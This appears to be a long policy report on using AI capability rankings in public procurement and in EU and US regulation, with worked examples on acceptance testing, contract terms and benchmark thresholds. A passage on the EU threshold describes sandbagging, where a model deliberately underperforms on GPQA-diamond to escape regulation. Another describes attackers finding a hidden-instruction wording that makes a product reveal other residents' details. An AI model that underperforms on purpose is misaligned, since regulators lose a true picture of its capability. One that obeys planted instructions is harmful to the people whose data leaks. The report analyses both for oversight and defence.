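People also tend to take "best" to mean "good enough". Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's company ratings with a C+, so "ranked first for safety" would be true but misleading. Sometimes a high score even indicates a risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI).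 The best models answered about 67% of the questions accurately, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A model that "tops the government's chemistry test" might therefore be the one that most needs safeguards.

Finally, readers may assume that a model with no published safety results has passed safety tests. Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Someone who saw only the company's results would find nothing alarming. CAISI prevents this misreading by stating under each of those headings that the developer reported no results.

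### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit ratings show what can happen when an outside opinion becomes part of the rules. A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. From the 1930s, US regulators used ratings to limit which bonds banks could hold, and later to set how much capital brokers needed and what money-market funds could buy. A good rating then gave a bond legal advantages as well as a better reputation. Investors had less reason to do their own analysis, and a downgrade could force many of them to sell at once.

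After the 2008 financial crisis, in which many highly rated mortgage securities failed, Congress ordered federal agencies to replace the references to credit ratings in their rules with their own standards of creditworthiness. The order is in Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The national bank regulator now asks whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments. A bank may still look at ratings, but it has to reach its own conclusion. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not finish removing the references from its main rule on money-market funds until 2015.

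The lesson about reliance also applies to AI. If the benefits office requires "a top-five model on the Intelligence Index", it hands part of its decision to a company that never agreed to make it. A change in the index could then disqualify a product that works as well as before. To apply the Dodd-Frank remedy, the office would instead set a maximum error rate on its own letters. It could still use the index to decide which products to try.

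Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A credit rating concerns one fairly well-defined event, default, and investors can check years later how often bonds with each rating defaulted. A capability index doesn't predict any single event, so nobody can check it that way. US law also provides for registering and supervising rating agencies, but not index makers. But capability indices have much less legal force than ratings had, so there is less legal reliance to undo. Virginia's face recognition law came closer to giving a score that force, since it made a test score a condition of approval, but the test was narrow and related to the task, and the law had an expiry date.

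### What publishers and vendors can do

Publishers can state the intended use next to the score. The UK institute's disclaimers are clear, but most are in general descriptions of its work. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment describes its scope without repeating NIST's policy on endorsement. A sentence such as "this result does not show that the model is safe or suitable for any particular use" would be more useful on the chart, because people share charts without the rest of the document.

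They can also show separate results, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, and put the developer's claims next to their own. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI quoted this and said that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but had scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose tasks were not public.

Evaluators should also name the configuration they tested. CAISI, for example, disclosed that it ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, the AI Security Institute wants readers to consider the computing budget behind any estimate of a model's cyber risk.

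A date is necessary because benchmarks wear out as well as models. Esposito and Zhang express this with a simple formula:

score = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error, for example from training on the test questions, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, which falls as its questions become too easy to separate the leading models. If B halves, the typical random error doubles. Newer questions can raise B again, but systematic error can make a score misleading even when the random error is small. Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark makers publish their procedures and keep the live questions secret.

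A vendor can avoid implying an endorsement by writing something like this: "In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed results on safeguards. Our product uses GLM-5.2 with our own filters and instructions, which CAISI has not tested." This is less impressive than "top-rated by the US government", so an honest vendor may lose business to rivals that use the shorter version. Buyers can remove that disadvantage by asking every bidder for the original page reporting the result and the name of the tested version.

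### Are flawed rankings still better than vendors' claims?

Buyers should still consider rankings, because the alternative is often a claim from the company selling the product. Independent evidence is scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose, though "entirely" is too strong given the work of CAISI and the AI Security Institute. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model did worse than on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report.

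Public rankings also make errors easier to find. Outsiders could see that the model Meta entered on the leaderboard differed from the one it released for download, and LMArena could rank both. Singh and colleagues could study private testing partly because LMArena had released some of its voting data. If Meta had only announced that people preferred Maverick in an internal trial, nobody outside the company could have checked the claim.

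The strongest reply is that people discount a vendor's boasts but may not discount a rank from a neutral source. A slightly inflated rank that a buyer trusts completely can do more damage than a wild claim that the buyer ignores. This is a good reason to correct rankings and label them better, but a weak reason to abandon them. For the benefits office, an outside tester's rank is a better reason to shortlist a product than anything in the vendor's brochure, but the office would still need to run the trial.

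## Running a purchase, from requirement to monitoring

The benefits office still has to choose a product, and a capability index can help with only part of that work. For each of the seven steps in a purchase, the table lists what an index contributes and a sign that somebody is relying on it too much.

| Step | What a capability index contributes | Sign of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Nothing | The requirement names a model or a rank instead of a job |
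| Set minimum requirements | A rough idea of what current models can manage | An index score replaces a limit on errors |
| Screen the market | A shortlist | A lead of a point or two eliminates a product |
| Ask for evidence | A check on the vendor's general claims about the model | The vendor answers a question about its product with the model's rank |
| Run an acceptance test | Hints about which tasks to test hardest | A high rank excuses a short test or a failed one |
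| Write the contract | Nothing | The contract promises a "leading model" but no error rate |
| Monitor | News of models that may be worth a trial | A higher score excuses a new model from testing |

### Define the use and its worst errors

The office should first decide whether to buy AI at all. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) found little guidance for public agencies on this question and proposed a four-step framework for answering it. If most of the office's letters fall into a dozen standard types, good templates may be enough for less money, and they avoid the risk of an AI system inventing a deadline.

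If the office goes ahead, it should describe the use precisely enough for a stranger to check. It could write, "The product drafts replies to letters about housing benefit, in English and Spanish. It can read the resident's own file, and a caseworker approves every draft." A vaguer description, such as "AI assistant for customer service", would let the vendor decide what counts as success.

The office then lists the errors it fears and separates the serious ones from the rest. A caseworker can fix a clumsy sentence in a minute. A wrong deadline is worse, but the office might tolerate it in 2% of drafts if a caseworker checks each draft against the file. It might class an error as serious if the draft reveals another resident's details or tells someone who is entitled to a benefit that they are not. Caseworkers should help write this list, because they know which mistakes have caused trouble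 before.

US federal agencies also have to judge early whether a use is likely to be "high-impact". OMB's purchasing memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), applies this label to AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to a public programme. The memo doesn't bind a city, but a city can usefully ask the same question. The product is probably not the main basis for a decision if caseworkers really check its drafts, but it probably is if they approve them unread, even when the written procedure requires a check.

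### Apply minimum requirements before ranking

Many buyers score each bid on several criteria and add up the weighted scores. This works badly when safety is one of the criteria. Suppose two products have the following scores out of 100, and the buyer weights capability at 70% and safety at 30%.

| Product | Capability | Safety | Weighted average | Meets a safety minimum of 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
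| A | 90 | 50 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 | No |
| B | 75 | 80 | 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 80 = 76.5 | Yes |

Product A wins on the average even though it falls 20 points short of the safety minimum. With these weights, one extra point of capability makes up for more than two lost points of safety. A product with a perfect capability score would beat B even if it scored only 22 for safety.

The result also depends on weights that nobody can justify to within a few points. A wins only if capability has more than two-thirds of the weight. At 65%, B would win by 76.75 to 76. An official who preferred A could get it chosen by arguing for a small change in the weights, and the committee might not notice what it had given up.

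The office should therefore apply its minimums first, drop any product that fails one, and then rank the rest. In this example, A fails a minimum and B is the only product left, so no ranking is needed. If several products pass, a weighted average of quality, price and speed is a reasonable way to choose, because all of them are acceptable.

Under OMB's companion memo on using AI, agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't meet OMB's minimum requirements, according to National Law Review.

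A fixed minimum of 70 rules out a product that scores 69 and admits one that scores 70, although the difference may be noise, so the office can run more trials on any product close to the minimum. It should also be wary of using a published safety score as the minimum, since another judge model might have given a different score. A limit on the errors the office has listed, measured on its own letters, is easier to defend to a losing bidder or a resident.

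### Screen with public scores

Testing takes staff time, so the office needs a shortlist. If a caseworker needs six minutes to grade a draft, 300 drafts from one product take 30 hours. Three products would take 90 hours and a dozen would take 360, more than two months of one person's work. The office can use public scores to narrow a dozen products to three with little staff time.

The office should drop only products whose models are far behind on the most relevant tests, and it should keep at least one cheap product. Researchers who examined more than 1,300 benchmark papers found none that met all of their criteria for public-sector work, so the office won't find a public score that is enough to choose a product. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo on defence purchasing from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also recommends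 putting tests for a specific use ahead of broad commercial metrics.

### Ask for evidence on the exact configuration

The office next asks each shortlisted vendor which system it is offering. The vendor should name the model and version, the reasoning setting, the standing instructions, the filters, and the tools and files the product can use. For each test result in its proposal, the vendor should also say which of these were the same in the test.

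Few vendors will have results for exactly this configuration, since the city's rulebook is new to them. In a good answer, the vendor admits this and explains what it has tested instead, perhaps a similar product for another city. Changing the subject to the model's rank is a worse answer.

A live demonstration can fill some of the gaps. M-25-22 recommends detailed demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including the agency's own network characteristics. The office should bring its own letters, because a vendor will choose letters that its product handles well. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that a demonstration on a separate connection to the model doesn't show the behavior of the service a business will actually use.

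### Run an acceptance test of the right size

An acceptance test needs enough letters to make a serious failure likely to show up if the product is prone to it. Let p be the true rate of serious failures and n the number of letters. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the office sets this chance to 5% and solves for p. A clean run of 300 letters puts the failure rate below 0.99% with 95% confidence, and a clean run of 3,000 lowers that limit to just under 0.1%. The limit is about 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many letters.

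A single failure doesn't have to end the test, provided that the office planned for it. More allowed failures require more letters:

| Serious failures allowed | Letters needed to show a rate below 1% | Letters needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The longer tests are less likely to reject a good product. If a product fails on only one letter in 1,000, a 300-letter test that allows no failures would reject it about 26% of the time. A 470-letter test that allows one failure would reject it about 8% of the time.

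The office must decide how many letters to test and how many attempts to allow before it starts. A product with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 letters without a failure. If the vendor can make a trivial adjustment and try again, up to five attempts in all, that chance rises to about 22%. Each attempt should use new letters, because otherwise the vendor can pass by fixing only the cases that failed.

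**Real cases.** The calculation only applies to letters like those in the test. Suppose 90% of the office's post is routine and never leads to a serious failure, while the other 10% is complicated and leads to one in 5% of drafts. The overall rate is 0.5%, or 200 serious failures a year in 40,000 drafts. A test of only routine letters would find none of them, however many letters it used. The office can avoid this problem by testing a random sample of last year's post. It could also test the complicated letters separately. If it finds no failures in 300 of them, failures on such letters probably affect less than 0.1% of all its drafts.

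Running each letter several times doesn't help much either. If the office runs 30 letters ten times each, it gets 300 drafts, but a product that handles a letter well once will probably do so again. In the worst case, the 300 drafts give no more information than 30 independent trials, which is far too few to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

**Attackers.** The formula also holds only if nobody chooses the letters to cause a failure. Suppose that one in 1,000 ways of wording a hidden instruction makes the product reveal someone else's details. A test with 300 random wordings would miss the problem 74% of the time. An attacker who can practise on the same model could try 3,000 wordings, with a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker would then use it in every letter, and the failure rate on those letters could be close to 100%.

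No number of ordinary trials can rule this out. The office should have someone try to break the product for a fixed number of days and record how far they get. It should also limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by giving the product access to only one resident's file at a time.

The test should include the caseworkers who will check the drafts, because they may trust the product too little as well as too much. The FAS memo describes a US military programme on autonomous air combat in which expert pilots could override the system and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A caseworker who rewrites every good draft does no harm to residents, but the city is paying for a product that saves no time.

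### What governments require

US federal rules mostly call for tests in the buyer's setting. M-25-22 requires agencies to test proposed solutions before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable". For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, which should be hidden from the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. The memo doesn't call for public benchmark scores.

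M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to older contracts renewed since then. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor. In May 2026, an OECD database entry, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), still described it as guidance for federal agencies.

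A later OMB memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers truthfulness and ideological neutrality in language models. Under it, agencies ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which usually report benchmark scores. This is the closest OMB comes to asking for the scores.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, has gone further with a standard contract clause. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and to suspend use at any time. According to Zava, the government can run these benchmarks on the system as set up for its users, so the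 clause combines a benchmark's fixed tasks with the buyer's own configuration.

GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only internally.

The UK relies on guidance. In its 2025 AI Playbook, the government asks departments to keep meaningful human control, manage a system over its whole life and involve procurement staff from the start. Neither the Playbook nor the UK digital office's advice on continuous evaluation makes a benchmark score a condition of purchase.

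The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in 2025, are a voluntary template with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the supplier tests the system before delivery, and does so in the public body's environment if that body asks. The template leaves acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer who copies it still has to write an acceptance test.

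### Write the contract

Ordinary software terms may not let the buyer test the product. Ho and Martin describe a law school, with experts in AI governance on its staff, that adopted a company's AI platform under a licence that barred any "test or review" of it. GSA's clause addresses this by overriding conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A city should ask for the same, because otherwise an employee who clicks to accept the vendor's terms might undo protections the city's lawyers negotiated.

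**Access for testing.** The contract should let the office test the live system whenever it likes, with its own letters, and discuss the results with others. Under M-25-22, vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for independent evaluation. If the vendor runs the tests, its results should be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract can't prohibit an agency from sharing the results internally.

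**Model changes.** The office needs time to test a replacement model before it loses the old one. GSA's clause requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to offer both models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and that the window is useless to a buyer who has no test cases ready. At six minutes per letter, a test of 300 letters takes 30 hours and fits into either window. A test of 3,000 letters takes 300 hours, so the office would need at least two people working on it full-time to finish within 30 days.

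The vendor often doesn't control when the underlying model is retired. If another company retires it, GSA's contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. A vendor that spent six weeks adapting its product would have left its customers less than three weeks to test it. The office should ask to see the original notice as well as the vendor's plan.

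M-25-22 encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the previous version if a new one falls short. This is a good term, but a vendor can't restore a model that the developer has switched off. The office also needs a way to work without the product for a few weeks, which might just mean keeping the old templates up to date.

**Incident notice.** When a GSA contractor identifies a material change that makes a model's output less accurate or weakens its safeguards, it has seven days to report the change. An office that uses the model to write 200 letters each working day could send 1,000 before it is notified. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. A city could copy the incident terms in an early draft of the clause, which required a report within 72 hours, daily updates after that, and preservation of records for 90 days (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA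 AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026).

The contract should use the office's list of serious failures to define an incident. Otherwise the vendor may report a stolen password but not a month of wrong refusals, because nothing in its computer systems went wrong.

**Exit.** The office should be able to end the contract without losing its records or paying twice for them. M-25-22 has terms on moving data and models to another vendor, transferring knowledge, and clear licences and prices. It also bars vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. GSA's clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data when the contract ends, including copies in fine-tuned models, search indexes and caches, and to document the deletion. The office should export what it needs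 and check the export before allowing the deletion.

If GSA ends a contract because the contractor is at fault, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the affected order, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order. A buyer with a similar cap should estimate what a replacement would cost before it signs.

A city doesn't have GSA's bargaining power, and a large vendor may refuse most of these changes. Of the four terms, access for testing deserves the most effort, because an office that can test the live system will find out about a bad update even if the vendor is slow to report it. A right to prompt notice is little help if the vendor hasn't noticed the problem.

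### Monitor the letters

Monitoring starts with the corrections caseworkers already make to drafts every day. If the software records each correction and its reason, a rise in corrected deadlines is an early warning. A fall could mean that the product has improved or that caseworkers have stopped reading carefully, so the office should keep planting a few errors to find out which.

For a more careful check, someone can review 100 random drafts each month. Suppose the product normally gets the deadline wrong in 2% of drafts. If the office investigates whenever it finds five or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of normal months. If an update raises the error rate to 6%, the office has about a 72% chance of catching the change in the first monthly sample and about a 92% chance of catching it within the first two. The sample is almost useless for detecting serious failures,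 which are too rare to show up in 100 drafts. To find those, the office depends on incident reports, residents' complaints and new acceptance tests.

M-25-22 suggests quarterly or twice-yearly evaluation as examples, depending on the programme's needs. FAS notes that there is no consensus on how often to repeat benchmark tests. The schedule matters less than testing whenever circumstances change, such as when there is a new model, new standing instructions, a change in benefit rules or a new group of residents.

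The office should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the product. OMB recommends setting such criteria and mentions changes in cost, needs and performance as possible reasons. After two years on a product, a team will find it easier to follow a rule it wrote at the start than to admit that the product has become too expensive or unreliable.

### When the buyer is small

A town with two caseworkers would find all this hard to do. If it sends 2,000 letters a year, a test that needs 3,000 would use more than a year's worth. The town has no data scientist, and its lawyer may have other duties. If only large cities can run a proper purchase, small towns will buy on reputation, which is largely based on rankings.

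The objection holds for the largest tests, but a small buyer rarely needs them. At 2,000 letters a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means two drafts a year with serious failures, and a careful caseworker should catch most such failures. Checking drafts will protect this town's residents better than spending the same time proving that the rate is below 0.1%. The 300-letter test costs only about $1,200 if a caseworker's time costs $40 an hour.

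Towns can also share the work. Ten towns under the same state rules could each contribute and grade 30 letters, which would take each town three hours and produce a 300-letter test. The result holds for all of them only if they use the same configuration. Each town should then add a few letters about its own rules and services, since a shared test can't cover those.

All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* proposes testing leading models on real policy and eligibility questions and publishing the results. This would give small buyers a much more relevant public score than a general index. It would still be a score for models, and the published questions could end up in training data. Buyers designing a test can use the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which sets out evaluation practices agreed by 30 experts. The main concern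 is that technical teams tend to test whether a product performs and forget to ask whether it helps anyone. The experts had projects in low- and middle-income countries in mind, but this concern applies to a town as well.

A pilot may be the cheapest option, because it produces test results from ordinary work. If the town's caseworkers check ten drafts a day and record every error, they will have 300 results in six weeks. The town should set the pass mark and the end date before it starts, since a pilot without them tends to become a purchase without anyone deciding to buy.

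A pilot is cheap only if the vendor doesn't require a large commitment. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that federal agencies can now get 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase. A town can't use that agreement, but it can ask its own vendor for a contract without a minimum, which matters more than a discount for a small trial.

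A town that can't run even a pilot can still buy the product for a less risky use, such as summarising incoming letters for caseworkers, who would still write the replies themselves. A bad summary could mislead a caseworker, but they could check it against the original letter.

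## Using a capability score to decide which models are regulated

The benefits office treats a high capability score as a reason to shortlist a product, but a regulator can treat the same score as a reason to give the developer more duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Crossing a regulatory line therefore doesn't mean the regulator has approved the model. A vendor who advertised its model as "classified by the EU" would only be telling buyers that it is powerful enough to need extra checks. Staying below the line isn't evidence that a model is safe, either.

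Every company wants the highest score it can get in a public ranking, but near a legal threshold, a company may prefer a score slightly lower than its model could achieve. A measure that works well for comparing products may therefore work badly for regulating them.

### How the EU picks out systemic-risk models

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

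AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model can drop below it when newer models overtake it, without becoming any less dangerous.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The count includes all operations meant to improve the model before release. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 operations on the main training and 2 × 10^24 each on generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, even though no single stage does.

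Computation is a crude measure of ability, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and it doesn't depend on the choice of test questions. The recital describes it as one relevant approximation and provides for the EU to adjust the figure and add benchmarks over time. The Commission can do both through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers in the main law.

The Act provides remedies when the presumption is wrong. A provider can contest it by showing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that the presumption misses, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with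 the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. The recital also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so a fairly ordinary model with an enormous number of users could qualify.

A company that contests the presumption has to argue that its model is not very capable, so this is one of the few situations in which a company benefits financially from a low score.

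The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million.

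### A benchmark formula for high-impact capabilities

Article 51 mentions benchmarks without naming any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how to fill this gap. They wrote it as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

The researchers wanted benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public, cheap to run and not yet saturated. As a rough guide, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They proposed six benchmarks and worked through an example with four of them:

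- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with ten answer options per question
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks

The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test agents on software and machine learning work. The study recommends using only a subset of each to save money.

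To combine the four scores, the researchers ran 33 models and applied principal component analysis, the method that *Safetywashing* used to build its capability score. For each benchmark, they subtracted the average score and divided by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results would not dominate. The resulting weighted combination accounted for 69% of the variation, and they treated it as general capability. With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the result is

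score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The last term sets the average of the 33 models at zero. The four weights differ mainly because the benchmarks have different spreads. Adjusted for spread, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total.

The threshold is the score of a model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99 that nine of the 33 models reached. They wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice by July 2025. Neither is in their table, but with o1-preview, an early version of o1, the threshold would be 2.79 and only two models would reach it. Whether to regulate nine models or two is a policy decision that cannot be settled statistically.

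Most models would not have to take every test. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where they need at least 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass both steps take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. The percentages are only illustrations, but leaving the agent tests until last makes sense because they are probably the most expensive.

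The researchers would revise the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. A benchmark would be due for replacement once the three best models scored within one percentage point of the maximum.

### An invented model near the threshold

Suppose a new model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval. It passes both early steps, so it receives an overall score. The last column shows the result if its GPQA-diamond score is 48% instead.

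| Benchmark | Weight | Score | Points | Points with 48% on GPQA-diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 1.04 | 0.97 |

The model is regulated if it scores 1.04 but not if it scores 0.97. The difference is about four wrong answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions, and luck could easily account for some of that. The 0.97 result is also a very close call, because the printed weights are rounded and give GPT-4o itself a score of 0.98, so a real rule would need weights with more decimal places.

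The type of average can also change whether a model is regulated. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe a simpler version in which each benchmark has about the same weight. Under that rule, the invented model would go unregulated even without losing any answers, because its plain average with the full 50% on GPQA-diamond is 63.75%, just below GPT-4o's 63.8%.

A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on GPQA-diamond, where losing about 1.5 percentage points would lower the model's overall score from 1.04 to 0.99. The same reduction would take a loss of 2.4 points on HumanEval. The early steps offer a larger loophole. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would have an overall score of 2.33, more than twice the threshold, but that score would never be checked because the model fails the first step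 by one point.

The study proposes several remedies. The regulator would prescribe exactly how to run each test, so that a developer couldn't choose a bad prompt. Developers would not be allowed to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. The regulator could look for such training with statistical analysis or hear about it from whistleblowers. It could also keep some test questions hidden. If the regulator got substantially better results than the developer with the same method, the regulator's results would count.

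These measures should catch a developer who hides 20 points. They are much less likely to catch one who hides two, since a two-point difference is neither "substantial" nor easy to tell from noise. It is therefore sensible to look more closely at every model near the line, on either side. In the study's data, Mistral Large scored 0.94 and GPT-4o scored 0.99, and it is hard to believe that Mistral Large poses less risk to Europe.

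A low score can also come from a bad test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of the 33 because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. The researchers acknowledge that their test of it was broken and that a real system would need to be much more rigorous. But a provider contesting its model's classification would have little reason to point out a fault that lowered the model's score.

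Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage sandbagging, because customers see a low score as a sign of a poor product. This works only while customers look at the benchmark, and a company loses nothing by doing badly on one that nobody advertises. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that companies have stopped reporting scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, presumably because the scores have stopped improving. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%.

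The proposed benchmarks have become outdated in the same way. According to the study, HumanEval might already have been saturated in May 2025. In CAISI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. A model with 90% on all four benchmarks would get 3.9 on the formula, where the highest possible score is 4.9. A threshold of 0.99 would cover many models that are far from the most advanced, while a threshold near the top would depend on a handful of questions, some of them probably faulty. The method could still work with harder benchmarks, but these numbers are now useful only as an illustration.

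### A second trigger

Even a perfect measure of capability would miss some dangerous models. In the companion study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. Vanschoren therefore proposes two triggers, one for capability and one for results on safety benchmarks. A separate study in the same collection covers reach.

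The safety trigger would focus on the four kinds of risk in the EU's code of practice for these models: large cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. These risks need separate tests written by people who know the relevant field. A biologist, for example, can judge better than a programmer whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would work.

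Safety tests mostly show whether a model would refuse harmful requests, so they can't replace a capability score in deciding which models are regulated. A very capable model that refuses reliably can still warrant regulation, since someone may find a way around its refusals.

To save money, Vanschoren would give the most rigorous safety tests only to models that cross a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This is practical, but it partly defeats the purpose. The high-risk criterion is supposed to add models with modest general scores, but a developer may not say that a model is meant for anything risky. Cheap tests would have to identify these models first, and the existing ones are not very good at it. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still under development and wants human testers to attack the models as well.

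### Computation thresholds in US state laws

American states have so far used the amount of computation to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Illinois law that requires annual audits uses the same figure, which is ten times the EU's.

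In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that the threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than this. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures, so a regulator relying on public estimates would have believed these models were covered.

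Better training methods get more ability out of the same computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a developer could build an equally capable one a year later with 3.3 × 10^25. Only the first model would be over the states' threshold, although both can do the same things.

Anthropic may still be covered by these laws. Its statement says "most", which allows for some models above the threshold, and under the Illinois law one such model is enough to cover a developer with sufficient revenue. However, duties that apply to each frontier model might not cover the models below the threshold, and a rival that kept all its models below it might avoid the duties altogether. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25. At a sixfold improvement each year, lowering the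 threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of improvement.

Counting computation is still useful as a first filter, especially for models nobody has tested yet. The EU's system is better protected against Anthropic's problem than the states' laws, because its compute threshold is lower and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

### The argument over pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed going further and using a different measure, pretraining loss, to slow development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made this suggestion in November and published the company's own losses. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss means the model gave more probability to the words that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

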